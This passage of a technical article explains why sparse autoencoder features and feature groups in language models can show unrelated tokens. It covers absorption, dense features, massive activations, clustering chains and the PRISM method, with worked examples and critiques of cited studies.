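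The number of features that can be active at once also matters. Suppose the SAE has two features, but a top-k rule allows only one to be active. If they represent medicine and insurance separately, the SAE always misses one concept in passages about both, and the average error is 0.4. Rotating the insurance feature to (0.62, 0.79), so that it also represents those passages, reduces the error to 0.09. The feature is still inactive on passages about medicine alone, because the medicine feature has a higher value there. Its activating tokens may therefore all seem related to insurance, but its promoted tokens would probably include medical words.

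Allowing both features to be active makes a clean solution possible but doesn't guarantee it. Features along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) also reconstruct every passage exactly, but the insurance feature is then weakly active on purely medical text. Both pairs have the same reconstruction error, but a penalty on the sum of activations favors the clean pair. If all decoder directions have length one, the sum for a medical passage is 1 with the clean features and about 1.27 with the mixed ones. Training favors merging concepts if too few features can be active, and may allow unnecessary mixtures if too many can be.

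These calculations show which solutions training rewards, not how often real SAEs arrive at them. They also leave out the thousands of other concepts that compete for the same features.

### Absorption removes tokens from the list

Sparsity can also cause the opposite problem, where a feature is inactive on a token that clearly fits it. Suppose one direction represents "begins with S" and another represents the word "short". The vector for "short" is then (1, 1), and the vector for any other word beginning with S is (1, 0).

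With one feature for each direction, both are active on "short", and their activations add up to 2. The "short" feature can instead point along (1, 1) and represent the whole vector alone, with an activation of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, but only one feature is active and the sum is lower, so the sparsity constraint favours this solution. The general feature can avoid "short" if its encoder points along (1, −1), which gives a positive value for other S-words and zero for "short". This is called absorption, because the narrower feature now also represents the general feature's direction on "short".

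Bricken and colleagues describe a gap of this kind. In random samples of text, their main Arabic feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "ال" ("the"), and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When an Arabic letter takes up two tokens, the main feature is typically active only on the second, and a different feature is active on the first. They don't establish that the sparsity penalty caused these gaps, but absorption would produce this pattern.

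Absorption explains why a feature fails to activate on some tokens we would expect it to, but not why it activates on unrelated ones. It may, however, add extra tokens to the list of those a feature promotes. The decoder of the "short" feature includes the direction for "begins with S", so the feature may also promote other S-words.

### Frequent tokens and shared spelling

An SAE's training text also affects which concepts get separate features. The reconstruction error is an average over all positions, so each token affects it in proportion to how often the token occurs. Lowering the error by 1 on a token that makes up 5% of the text improves the average as much as lowering it by 1,000 on a token that makes up 0.005%.

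*Tokenized SAEs* argues that SAEs memorise common tokens and short phrases. Some short phrases in the training corpus are more than a million times as common as others. The activation vectors also depend heavily on the last few tokens. In GPT-2 Small, vectors computed from only the last three tokens are generally close to those computed from the full text. An SAE can therefore reduce much of its error by learning what the model does with common tokens, and its error is lower for more frequent tokens.

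The paper estimates that 35% to 45% of the features in one set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In its account, the most common tokens each have their own feature, while less common ones share a feature with tokens that the model represents similarly. Smaller SAEs need more sharing. Small SAEs have no room for features that represent one token or a small set, medium-sized ones have features for several tokens, and large ones have features for specific tokens.

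To test this, the researchers gave the model each token on its own, after a start-of-text marker, and recorded which features became strongly active. This shows that a token can activate a feature without context, but not that the feature's main purpose is to represent that token. A modified SAE provides better evidence. It has a table that supplies a standard vector for each token, so its features only need to represent what the context adds. Fewer than 5% of its features are active on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, average complexity on a 1-to-5 scale rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for the standard design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for the top-k design. The samples are small, but the table seems to free features to represent other patterns.

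According to *Tokenized SAEs*, tokens that share a feature are usually similar in meaning. But a model's vectors also carry information about spelling, so words with the same letters might share a feature too. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give two examples from Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. A feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" activates on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". Another, labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, activates on "morsel" and "morals". Ronge and colleagues conclude that the features represent the letter sequences "coff" and "mor".

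They also suppressed the coffee feature while the model continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote about a "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it used other words, such as "casket". The intervention removed the spelling but kept the meaning, which is good evidence for their interpretation, although it comes from a single prompt.

A third feature is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also responds to "exposure" in photography. Suppressing the feature made the model avoid the word when describing camera settings. Ronge and colleagues can't tell whether the feature combines several concepts or just has a poor label. The simplest reading is that it represents the word "exposure" in any sense.

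Ronge and colleagues see the coffee and Morocco features as evidence against the claim that SAEs find human concepts. That is fair for the concepts in the labels, but people can also understand the pattern "words containing 'coff'", and a feature that consistently activates on it isn't polysemantic in the usual sense. The unrelated meanings come from English spelling, and the automatic label names the more common word. Because the researchers chose their examples, the study shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

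### Features active almost everywhere

Some features are active so often that almost any token can appear in their lists. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) investigates whether "dense" features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, represent something in the language model or are a side effect of SAE training.

They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, identified the directions of its dense features, and removed those directions from all the activation vectors. A new SAE trained on the modified activations had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still had many dense features. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Dense features therefore depend on something in the model's activations, not just on SAE training.

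Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, such as a token's position relative to an average position. For a feature i, Sun and colleagues measure this with

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e and d are the encoder and decoder directions. Two exactly opposite features score 1, because both cosines are −1. Most features that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Reading one of these features alone can be confusing, because its tokens may be the ones on one side of an arbitrary dividing line.

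Some dense features have recognisable functions:

- Features found mostly in early layers track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph.
- Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- In the last layer, 21 dense features promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- A few affect how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair, the predictions became less evenly spread.

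The letter features suggest an explanation for the "coff" feature, which is in layer 29 of Llama's 32 layers. Sun and colleagues also found features in Gemma's last layer that are much less dense and promote tokens beginning with "br" or "cur". The "coff" feature might help the model choose a spelling too. This explanation fits the "mor" feature less well, because that feature is in layer 18.

One type of feature seems to have a different meaning in each text. A pair of features in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified one feature of a pair at a time and had a language model judge which feature's active passages the new output resembled. For the most successful pairs, the model rated 2% to 5% of cases as unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53%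 to 80% when they came from other texts. Tokens collected from many texts would therefore look unrelated even if the feature had a clear role within each text. The researchers caution that these features might instead represent some general property that is hard to recognise.

Ronge and colleagues describe more extreme features in Llama 3.1, which are active on more than 90% of tokens. One is labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" but is active on 96.67% of tokens. They count such activations as spurious because the activations clearly don't indicate the subject in the label.

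The two studies are compatible. Ronge and colleagues show that the labels are wrong, while Sun and colleagues show that frequent activation doesn't make a feature meaningless. Neither group tested whether the Llama features have a function. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features they found and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser ones.

Token rankings reveal little about a feature like the climate one. Its base firing rate is 96.67%, and no token can have a firing rate above 100%, so no token's lift can exceed 1/0.9667, or about 1.03.

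### Unusually large activation vectors

Ronge and colleagues also found features that activate most strongly on the start-of-text marker. A feature labelled "occurrences of the word 'this'" reaches 245 on the marker, and one labelled as phrases about weight loss reaches 100.5. As in the overlap example, a long enough vector can activate a feature strongly even if it points in quite a different direction from the feature.

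Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study how such vectors affect SAE training. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the activation vectors, at a few token positions. They make the vectors vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component. This direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models studied.

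An SAE can represent this direction with one feature or with several that point partly along it. Suppose a token has a value of 100 along the main direction and zero along another. One feature along (1, 0) with an activation of 100 reconstructs it exactly. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 83.3, also reconstruct it because their second coordinates cancel. A top-k SAE limits only the number of active features, so a limit of 64 does little to favor the first solution. If the second direction represents legal language, the (0.6, 0.8) feature could activate moderately on legal text and extremely strongly on the start-of-text marker.

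Delisle and Tan trained top-k SAEs on 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, usually with five random starts per model. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions got worse without them, then checked whether each feature had a match in an SAE trained from another start. Two features matched if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Most of the important features without a match pointed partly along the main direction. Only 38 to 106 features in each SAE did so, about 1% of all active features.

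The effect can also hide poor reconstruction. If the main direction accounts for a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the main direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. A nearly perfect overall score therefore doesn't mean that an SAE represents the rest of the text well.

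The researchers' main remedy is to remove the first principal component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the seven models where the most important features were less reproducible than average, the share of those features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding features that point partly along the main direction from the ranking had a similar effect without retraining. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, adding a penalty on the sum of activations raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. This fits the idea that top-k training allows mixtures that a penalty on activations would discourage.

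The study tests automatic descriptions of the 100 most important features but doesn't examine token lists. For Pythia-1.4B, the remedy raised the descriptions' score from 0.551 to 0.732 with one explainer and from 0.669 to 0.743 with another, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores also rose for GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen, but fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Part of the improvement may come from scoring different features, since the remedy also changes which ones rank as most important.

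Excluding the first position in each text is a simpler precaution, but it doesn't always work. It reduces the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the large vectors are mostly at the start-of-text marker. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so other tokens must have very large vectors too.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can affect the same feature, and some have similar effects. For example, overlapping directions and massive activations can both put an unrelated token at the top of a feature's list of activating tokens. A massive activation should affect many features at the same token positions, while an ordinary overlap involves a particular pair of directions.

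| Cause | Sign in the token list | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | Tokens from an unrelated concept, sometimes at the top | Divide w·x by the length of x; the ratio should be low for the intruders |
| Weak, unspecific activity | Odd tokens only at low activations | Set a minimum activation and see whether the list becomes coherent |
| Hedging | Extra tokens from a concept that often accompanies the main one | Test passages with only one of the concepts, and look for separate features in a wider SAE |
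| Absorption | A token that fits the label is missing | Find out whether a narrower feature is active on that token |
| Memorised token or spelling | One word in several senses, or words with the same letters | Replace the word with a synonym, such as "casket" for "coffin" |
| Dense feature | Almost any token, none with a high lift | Look up the feature's overall firing rate, and search for a feature with the opposite direction |
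| Massive activations | A start-of-text marker or a few other tokens with activations far above the rest | See whether the same positions lead the lists of many features, then exclude them and rank again |

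## Why do groups of similar features contain unrelated tokens?

A group of features can contain unrelated tokens even if each feature has one clear meaning. Researchers usually form groups after training, by choosing a measure of similarity and a rule for grouping features by that measure. Either choice can put together features that have no meaning in common.

Grouping features is still useful because an SAE often spreads one concept over many of them. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) identified 77 features of an SAE for Mistral-7B that respond to the names of months. The 12 features that contribute most to the model's representation of months account for only 28% of the set's activation on those names. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) want to know what behaviour a model will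 learn from a dataset, and they group features because an SAE can split one behaviour over several narrow ones.

### What counts as similar

| Two features are similar if | What this overlooks |
|---|---|
| their decoder directions have a high cosine | whether they are ever active on the same text, and what later layers do with them |
| they are active on the same tokens | alternatives that exclude each other, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" |
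| they are active in the same passages | which tokens they respond to within the passage |
| they change the model's output in the same way | differences in what activates them |
| their token lists overlap | the contexts, and different words for the same thing |

Decoder cosine is the easiest to compute, since it needs no text. Mistral-7B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore not due to chance, but it need not reflect a shared meaning. If two features each have a cosine of 0.71 with the main direction that massive activations create, their cosine with each other is about 0.5, even if the remaining parts of their directions are orthogonal.

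Features for one concept can also point in very different directions. Dalili and Mahdavi show that Mistral-7B represents the months as a ring, in calendar order. If an SAE had one feature per month, evenly spaced on a perfect ring, neighbouring months would have a cosine of 0.87, January and April would have a cosine of 0, and January and July would be exact opposites. A rule that required every pair in a group to be similar would split the months into separate groups.

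Decoder cosine also does not determine a feature's effect on the output. For example, two features with decoder directions (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) have a cosine of 0.84, but they have opposite effects if later layers respond only to the second coordinate. In that case, features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) have the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.28.

Grouping features by their effect can also put unrelated tokens together. The feature that predicts "board" by repeating an earlier pair of tokens would be grouped with any other feature that promotes "board", such as one that is active on "chalk". The tokens promoted by the group would be coherent, but its activating tokens would be assorted words that can come before "board".

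### Features that are active together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom group features that are active on the same tokens, using SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They score each pair by its Jaccard similarity:

J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

They then raise the minimum score for a link until the largest connected group has at most 200 features. Most features end up with no links. The remaining groups are smaller and fewer in wider SAEs, which fits the idea that narrow features can activate more independently.

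Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens that activate both features by the number that activate at least one. This keeps a feature that is active almost everywhere from linking to everything else, but it also gives a low score when one feature's tokens are a small subset of another's. If one feature is active on 100 tokens, all of them among the 10,000 that activate a broader feature, their similarity is only 0.01.

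Some of these groups look mixed because their features work in combination. One group in layer 12 of Gemma responds to the token "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a central feature that is active in every such phrase, and others for phrases such as "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" features are both active, the phrase is usually an intermediate one such as "most of". As the "all of" feature becomes stronger relative to the "some of" feature, the phrases move from "many of" towards "almost all of". The activating tokens alone don't show this pattern, because they are all the same word. Labelling each feature separately would also leave "most of" without a label.

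In another example, from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, a group has one feature for each day of the week and an eighth that, together with the day features, marks tokens without a leading space, such as "Monday" at the start of a line. The eighth feature's top tokens don't reveal this role, and it appears to be a duplicate of the "Tuesday" feature.

Features can also be active together because a word is ambiguous. A group of five GPT-2 features covers uses of "how", including degree ("how difficult this issue is") and questions ("How did you guys meet?"). When the use is clear, mostly the features for that use are active. In "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, the activation is divided among several features. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the model's uncertainty about the meaning. If so, the features are grouped because they represent competing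 meanings of "how" rather than the same meaning.

These examples show that such groups exist but not how common they are, because Clarke and colleagues searched for interpretable ones by hand. They also found a Gemma group that covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but leaves out "one". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the activation vectors, to detect number words. The SAE feature closest to the probe's direction is most active on "one", yet it is rarely active together with the other number features. Grouping by cosine similarity would include this feature, even though grouping by co-occurrence leaves it out. They suspect that absorption is the cause.

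Bhalla and colleagues count features as similar if they are active in the same samples of text, even on different tokens. They measure this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two features are active independently of each other and 1 if knowing whether one is active is enough to know whether the other is. They link the top 1% of pairs and use the Leiden algorithm to find sets of features with more links among them than expected by chance. Dropping groups of fewer than four features leaves 814 groups.

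One of their groups covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship. Features for verse numbers, quotation marks and the word "lamb" could all join such a group because they would often be active in the same passages. The tokens would look unrelated even though the passages share an obvious subject. The cut-off is also relative, so it always keeps 1% of pairs, even if some of them are weak.

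Mutual information also doesn't distinguish features that tend to occur together from features that tend not to. Two features that are each active in half the samples, but never in the same one, get a perfect score of 1. This matters little for rare features, because two features that are each active in 1% of samples and never coincide score only about 0.002.

Bhalla and colleagues used a dataset of preferred and rejected answers to predict which groups of features would become more or less active after they trained a Llama model on it. Their predictions explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes when they considered only the responses, and 58% when they also considered the type of prompt. This is good evidence that the groups summarise changes in behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the features in each group share a meaning, because a group's score combines all its features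 and can be accurate even if a few of them don't belong.

### How a chain joins distant members

Many methods link two features if their similarity exceeds a threshold, then treat every connected set as a group. Dalili and Mahdavi do this with the decoder directions of a Mistral-7B SAE, using a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5. A feature needs only one link to join a group, so a group can contain two features that are not at all similar to each other.

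A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. If A and B are 60° apart, and so are B and C, the angle between A and C can be anything up to 120°. The lowest possible cosine between them is therefore

cos 120° = 2 × 0.5² − 1 = −0.5

Suppose two features are linked when their directions have a cosine of at least 0.5, and linked features go in the same group. The directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, 0.87) then form one group because B is linked to both A and C, even though A and C have a cosine of −0.5. Adding D = (−1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.5 with C, puts A in the same group as its exact opposite. For a general threshold c, two directions linked to the same third direction can have a cosine as low as 2c² − 1, so c has to be at least 0.71 to rule out a negative value.

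In a space with thousands of dimensions, the worst case is unlikely. The parts of A and C that B doesn't share will usually be nearly at right angles, which gives A and C a cosine of about 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A third link would lower it to about 0.13. A long chain is therefore more likely to contain unrelated features than opposite ones. Dalili and Mahdavi's rule permits such chains, but they report only the sizes and dimensions of their groups, not the tokens, so we can't tell whether any formed in Mistral.

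Their measurements give some idea of how closely the features in a group are related. For each group of more than three features, they counted the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance between the feature directions. The median ratio of features to components is 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, whose features they grouped by a different method. They interpret this as a sign that several features share a low-dimensional structure. But directions at right angles to each other would give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, depending on the size of the group, because capturing 80% of the variance takes only about 80% of the components. The Mistral groups are only slightly more compact than that.

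Chains do form in practice. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained an SAE on a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. They grouped 258 of its features by the correlation between the scenes on which they were active, and varied the threshold:

| Minimum correlation | Group sizes | Features in a group |
|---|---|---|
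| 0.20 | 238 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 161 |
| 0.40 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 128 |

At a similarity threshold of 0.35, the four groups correspond to slow straight driving, left turns, fast straight driving and right turns. At 0.20, weak links join nearly all the features into one group that mixes these kinds of driving. The model isn't a language model, but the grouping rule works the same way on any features.

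The check that Gagvani and colleagues used would have missed the problem. They took the 50 scenes that activated each group most and calculated the percentage with the same intended route. The merged group scored 100% because all 50 of its top scenes showed straight driving. A group's strongest examples can all come from one part of the group, just as a single feature's strongest examples can all come from one part of its activity. Sampling examples separately for each feature in the group would have revealed the mixture.

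A chain can follow a real progression, as in the ring of months, where January would connect to July through the months between them. A reader can't tell from the links alone whether a chain does this or drifts from one subject to another, so they have to compare the contexts of features at opposite ends.

### Common tokens as links

Two features with different subjects can look similar because both are often active on the same common token. Suppose that 60% of one feature's activations fall on commas, 20% on "river" and 20% on "bank", while another feature's fall 60% on commas, 20% on "protein" and 20% on "cell". The cosine between these two distributions is 0.82, but it would be zero without the commas. Weighting tokens by lift would reduce the problem for the same reason it helps with a single feature's list.

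Start-of-text markers can have a similar effect on co-occurrence. If two features are both active on the markers of 10,000 texts, and each is also active on 2,000 tokens where the other is not, their Jaccard similarity is 10,000 / 14,000, or 0.71. Clarke and colleagues found that in Gemma, activity on the marker linked so many features that only a very high threshold could separate them, so they excluded special tokens from the counts. They didn't need to do this for GPT-2, because the SAE's training data already excluded the marker.

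A shared token can also make a group look more coherent than it is. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) links features in different layers and groups them using community detection algorithms, including Leiden. One group contains an early feature for the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a later feature that specialises in court evidence. In another, an early feature responds to "special" in several contexts, and a later one responds to "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. The token lists for these groups would look consistent, and only the contexts would show that the features respond to different things.

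### Methods that place every feature

Connected groups at least leave out features that have no strong links. The k-means algorithm assigns every feature to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, however far away. A feature unlike all the others is still put in a group, so its tokens appear alongside unrelated ones.

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues use k-means to sort 2,048 features of a GPT-2 Small SAE into ten groups. Their main interest is in a new measure of similarity, which compares how tokens occur together around each feature's activations. They ran the model on about 79,000 tokens of text generated from templates, including code, web addresses, emails and prose in several languages. For each feature, the procedure was as follows:

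1. Collect the tokens near the feature's stronger activations and keep the 30 most frequent.
2. Link two tokens if they occur together near these activations at least three times.
3. Give each token a number based on how often it occurs with the others, then average it with its neighbours' numbers, three times over.
4. Sort the resulting numbers into 64 bins and count the tokens in each.

Two features are similar if their bin counts are similar. The comparison doesn't use the identity of the tokens, so a feature surrounded by Spanish words could match one surrounded by brackets if the pattern of links were the same. We should therefore expect unrelated tokens in one group. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues wanted to find common structure in features whose token lists look unrelated.

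To evaluate the groups, they labelled each feature as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, according to the most common type among its 30 tokens. They then calculated purity:

P = (1/N) Σ n_c

Here N is the number of features, and n_c is the number in group c that have the group's most common label.

| Similarity measure | Purity of symbolic groups | Purity of alphabetic groups | Overall purity |
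|---|---|---|---|
| Token graph | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.760 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.754 |
| Plain token counts | 0.894 | 0.749 | 0.854 |

The main result, 0.516 versus 0.000, is less dramatic than it looks, because zero means only that alphabetic features weren't the most common type in any of the ten groups based on decoder cosine. A group that was 40% alphabetic and 60% symbolic would have added nothing to the alphabetic score. The token graph produced one alphabetic group, in which 83 of the 161 features (0.516) were alphabetic.

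The overall score for decoder cosine is probably just the share of symbolic features in the sample. If symbolic features are the most common type in every group, P equals that share however the method groups the features. Two altered versions of the token graph that also produced no alphabetic group scored the same 0.754. Putting all 2,048 features into one group would presumably give that score too. The unaltered token graph scored 0.006 higher, a difference of about 12 features. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues advise caution about such a small difference.

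The alphabetic group also depends on details of the method. It disappears if the links are unweighted, or if an approximation of word order replaces the two-way links, but shuffling the numbers attached to the tokens slightly raises the purity. Plain token counts do better on every measure, including the purity of alphabetic groups. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the labels come from the same lists of 30 tokens that the counts describe.

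Even a perfect purity score would be weak evidence that the tokens in a group have related meanings. "Protein", "coffin" and "Thursday" are all alphabetic, so a group of features for these unrelated words could have a purity of 1. A coherent group for mathematics, with some features that respond to "theta" and others to "=", would score lower because "=" is not alphabetic. A better test would label features by subject or function, based on their contexts, and compare the groups' purity with that of random groups of the same sizes.

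### Learning the groups during training

Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE that learns groups from the start. Each group switches on or off as a whole and has several decoder directions that can vary together. Their main version for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. Group membership is part of the model, so this method avoids thresholds and chains, but a group can still cover a broad subject. For example, one group responds to days, months, years and seasons. A bare list of its tokens would include "Friday", "1998" and "winter" without showing that they occupy separate regions within the group.

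Such a group keeps information that is hard to express in a label. Dalili and Mahdavi tested how well a simple classifier could identify a token within a family, such as which weekday it was. The classifier was right 86.2% of the time using one of their groups, and 68.9% using up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. Yet automated descriptions of the groups scored 83.2%, slightly below the 86.3% to 88.4% for ordinary features. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that a single description may not capture a unit that combines several related values.

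Groups can also overlap. In a smaller version of the same SAE, Dalili and Mahdavi measured the largest cosine between a direction in one group and a direction in the other for each pair of the 500 most active groups. The median was 0.131, roughly what random orientations would give. Of the nearly 125,000 pairs, 200 (about 0.16%) exceeded 0.5. For those pairs, text that strongly activates one group could also produce some activity in the other, just as overlapping directions affect a single feature. The cosines don't show whether these groups have related meanings.

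### A comparison with groups found without an SAE

If a very different method puts the same tokens together, the grouping is less likely to come from the SAE or the clustering rule. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison by grouping occurrences of tokens instead of features. For each of 780,000 pairs of a context and the token that follows it, the paper estimates how every attention head in the small model Pythia-14M would respond if that pair became slightly more common in the training data. It treats pairs with similar responses as neighbours.

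Their clustering method is also less prone to chains. It looks for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the number of links that leave the set divided by the total number of link ends in it. Suppose two sets of ten items are each fully linked internally, and one link connects the two sets. Each set has 91 link ends, two for each of its 45 internal links and one for the link that leaves, so its conductance is 1/91, or about 0.01. A search for low conductance would find the two sets, whereas a method based on connected groups would merge all twenty items because of the one link.

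This produced 510 clusters. Some contain different tokens with the same role, such as "thus" and "therefore", or the endings "'m" and "'ve". The method also puts different uses of the same token in different clusters, such as asterisks for multiplication and for emphasis in formatted text, or full stops in decimal numbers and at the ends of sentences.

Gordon and colleagues then looked in SAEs for the larger Pythia-70M to find features that were active on most of a cluster's tokens. With a threshold of 80%, 259 of the 510 clusters had a match. The baseline rates were mostly below 5%, so features that are active almost everywhere can't explain most of the matches. About half of the clusters seem to correspond to something that an SAE also finds, even in a different model.

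A match doesn't show that the feature and the cluster cover the same tokens. A feature active on every asterisk could match both asterisk clusters, even though it combines two uses that the other method separates. The 251 clusters without a match are harder to interpret. The smaller model may treat those tokens differently, the SAE may divide them among several features, or the cluster may not correspond to a single concept. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters stay coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the difference between models is less likely to explain all the unmatched clusters.

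## How can mixed features be detected and their meanings separated?

Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages, 700 about volcanoes and 300 about tax returns, and equally strong on both topics. A language model shown mostly volcano passages will label it "volcanic eruptions". In a detection test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages, a perfect scorer using this label would miss only the 30 active passages about tax returns, getting 170 of 200 answers right, or 0.85. That is above the median of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found, so the score would not reveal that the label is incomplete. Finding the tax returns requires looking for groups among the contexts or measuring how much of the feature's activity the label misses.

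### Describing each context cluster

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature several descriptions instead of one. The method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Run the model on 512-token texts from C4, average the feature's activation over each text, and take 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages.
2. Turn each text into a sentence embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of the whole text, and sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
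3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, the 20 texts with the highest average activation in each cluster, with brackets around the strongest tokens, and ask what they have in common.

A lower average cosine similarity between the five descriptions then indicates a more mixed feature. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For the invented feature, some clusters would be about volcanoes and others about tax returns, so PRISM would probably find both meanings.

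The sampling works less well for rare features. If a feature is active on 0.001% of tokens, scattered at random, only about 0.5% of the texts contain an active token. Half of the 1,000 sampled texts would then have no activation. PRISM gives Gemini only the positive activations, but the inactive texts still influence the clusters. PRISM is also slow. It takes nine minutes per feature, so one graphics processor would need about 102 days for an SAE with 16,384 features.

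To test a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then compared how strongly the feature activated on these and on 1,000 other texts. The score is the share of pairs, with one text from each group, in which the text written for the description has the higher activation, so guessing gives about 0.5. They used about 60 features per model to compare their method with existing ones that write one description per feature.

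| Features | Best of five PRISM descriptions | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The paper emphasises the best score among five descriptions, which will usually be higher than the score of a single description even if all five are poor. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65 and the average was 0.52. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is well above 0.65, so its descriptions contain information about the neurons. PRISM has no clear advantage when its average score is compared with that of a single description, which is a fairer comparison because every correct description should activate the feature. On SAE features,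 even the best of five is no better than the single description.

SAE features may score low partly because the formula counts a pair as correct only if the written text has the higher activation. An SAE feature is often zero on both texts, and if the code follows the formula, each of these ties counts as an error. This could explain why the average for Gemma Scope is below 0.5, and it weakens the paper's conclusion that neurons are easier to interpret than SAE features. A second score, based on the difference in mean activation, doesn't settle which are easier to interpret, because its standard deviations for SAE features are at least three times its means.

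### When clusters and meanings don't match

K-means always returns five clusters, however many meanings the feature has. In one of the paper's examples, nearly all five descriptions mention units of time. Their high similarity reveals the repetition, but the score is harder to interpret for a feature with two meanings. Suppose two descriptions of the same topic have a similarity of 0.9, and two of different topics have a similarity of 0.3. If three clusters are about volcanoes and two are about tax returns, the average over the ten pairs is 0.54. If the split is four to one, the average is 0.66, although the feature is the same. A meaning that appears in only 20 of the 1,000 texts may not get a cluster at all.

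One remedy is to try several numbers of clusters and test each description on the texts of the other clusters. If a description fits another cluster's texts as well as it fits its own, the two clusters probably belong together. The PRISM researchers leave the effect of the number of clusters to future work. They report a high correlation between PRISM's similarity scores and human ratings, but the ratings came from one co-author and covered only six features.

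The embeddings cause a different problem, because a vector for a 512-token text mostly reflects its topic. A feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" could therefore produce clusters about cooking, sport and politics. The brackets make it possible for Gemini to detect that the token is always the same, but the prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT just list the highlighted words!" and asks for overarching concepts, which may steer it towards the topics. The feature would then seem to have several meanings when it has one. A feature with two meanings can also seem to have only one. If it is active on both "plaintiff" and semicolons in legal documents, all the texts may end up in clusters about law.

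*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found signs of this weakness when it used embeddings to score features. A feature scored well if its activating passages were closer to each other than to inactive ones. These scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human judgments, compared with 0.84 for a language model that read the passages. Paulo and Belrose think the main reason is that embeddings are not very sensitive to the activating token. The evidence is indirect because their embedding model was much smaller than PRISM's. But PRISM's texts are 16 times as long, so each token affects the embedding less. Embedding only a short passage that ends at the activating token should help.

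### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

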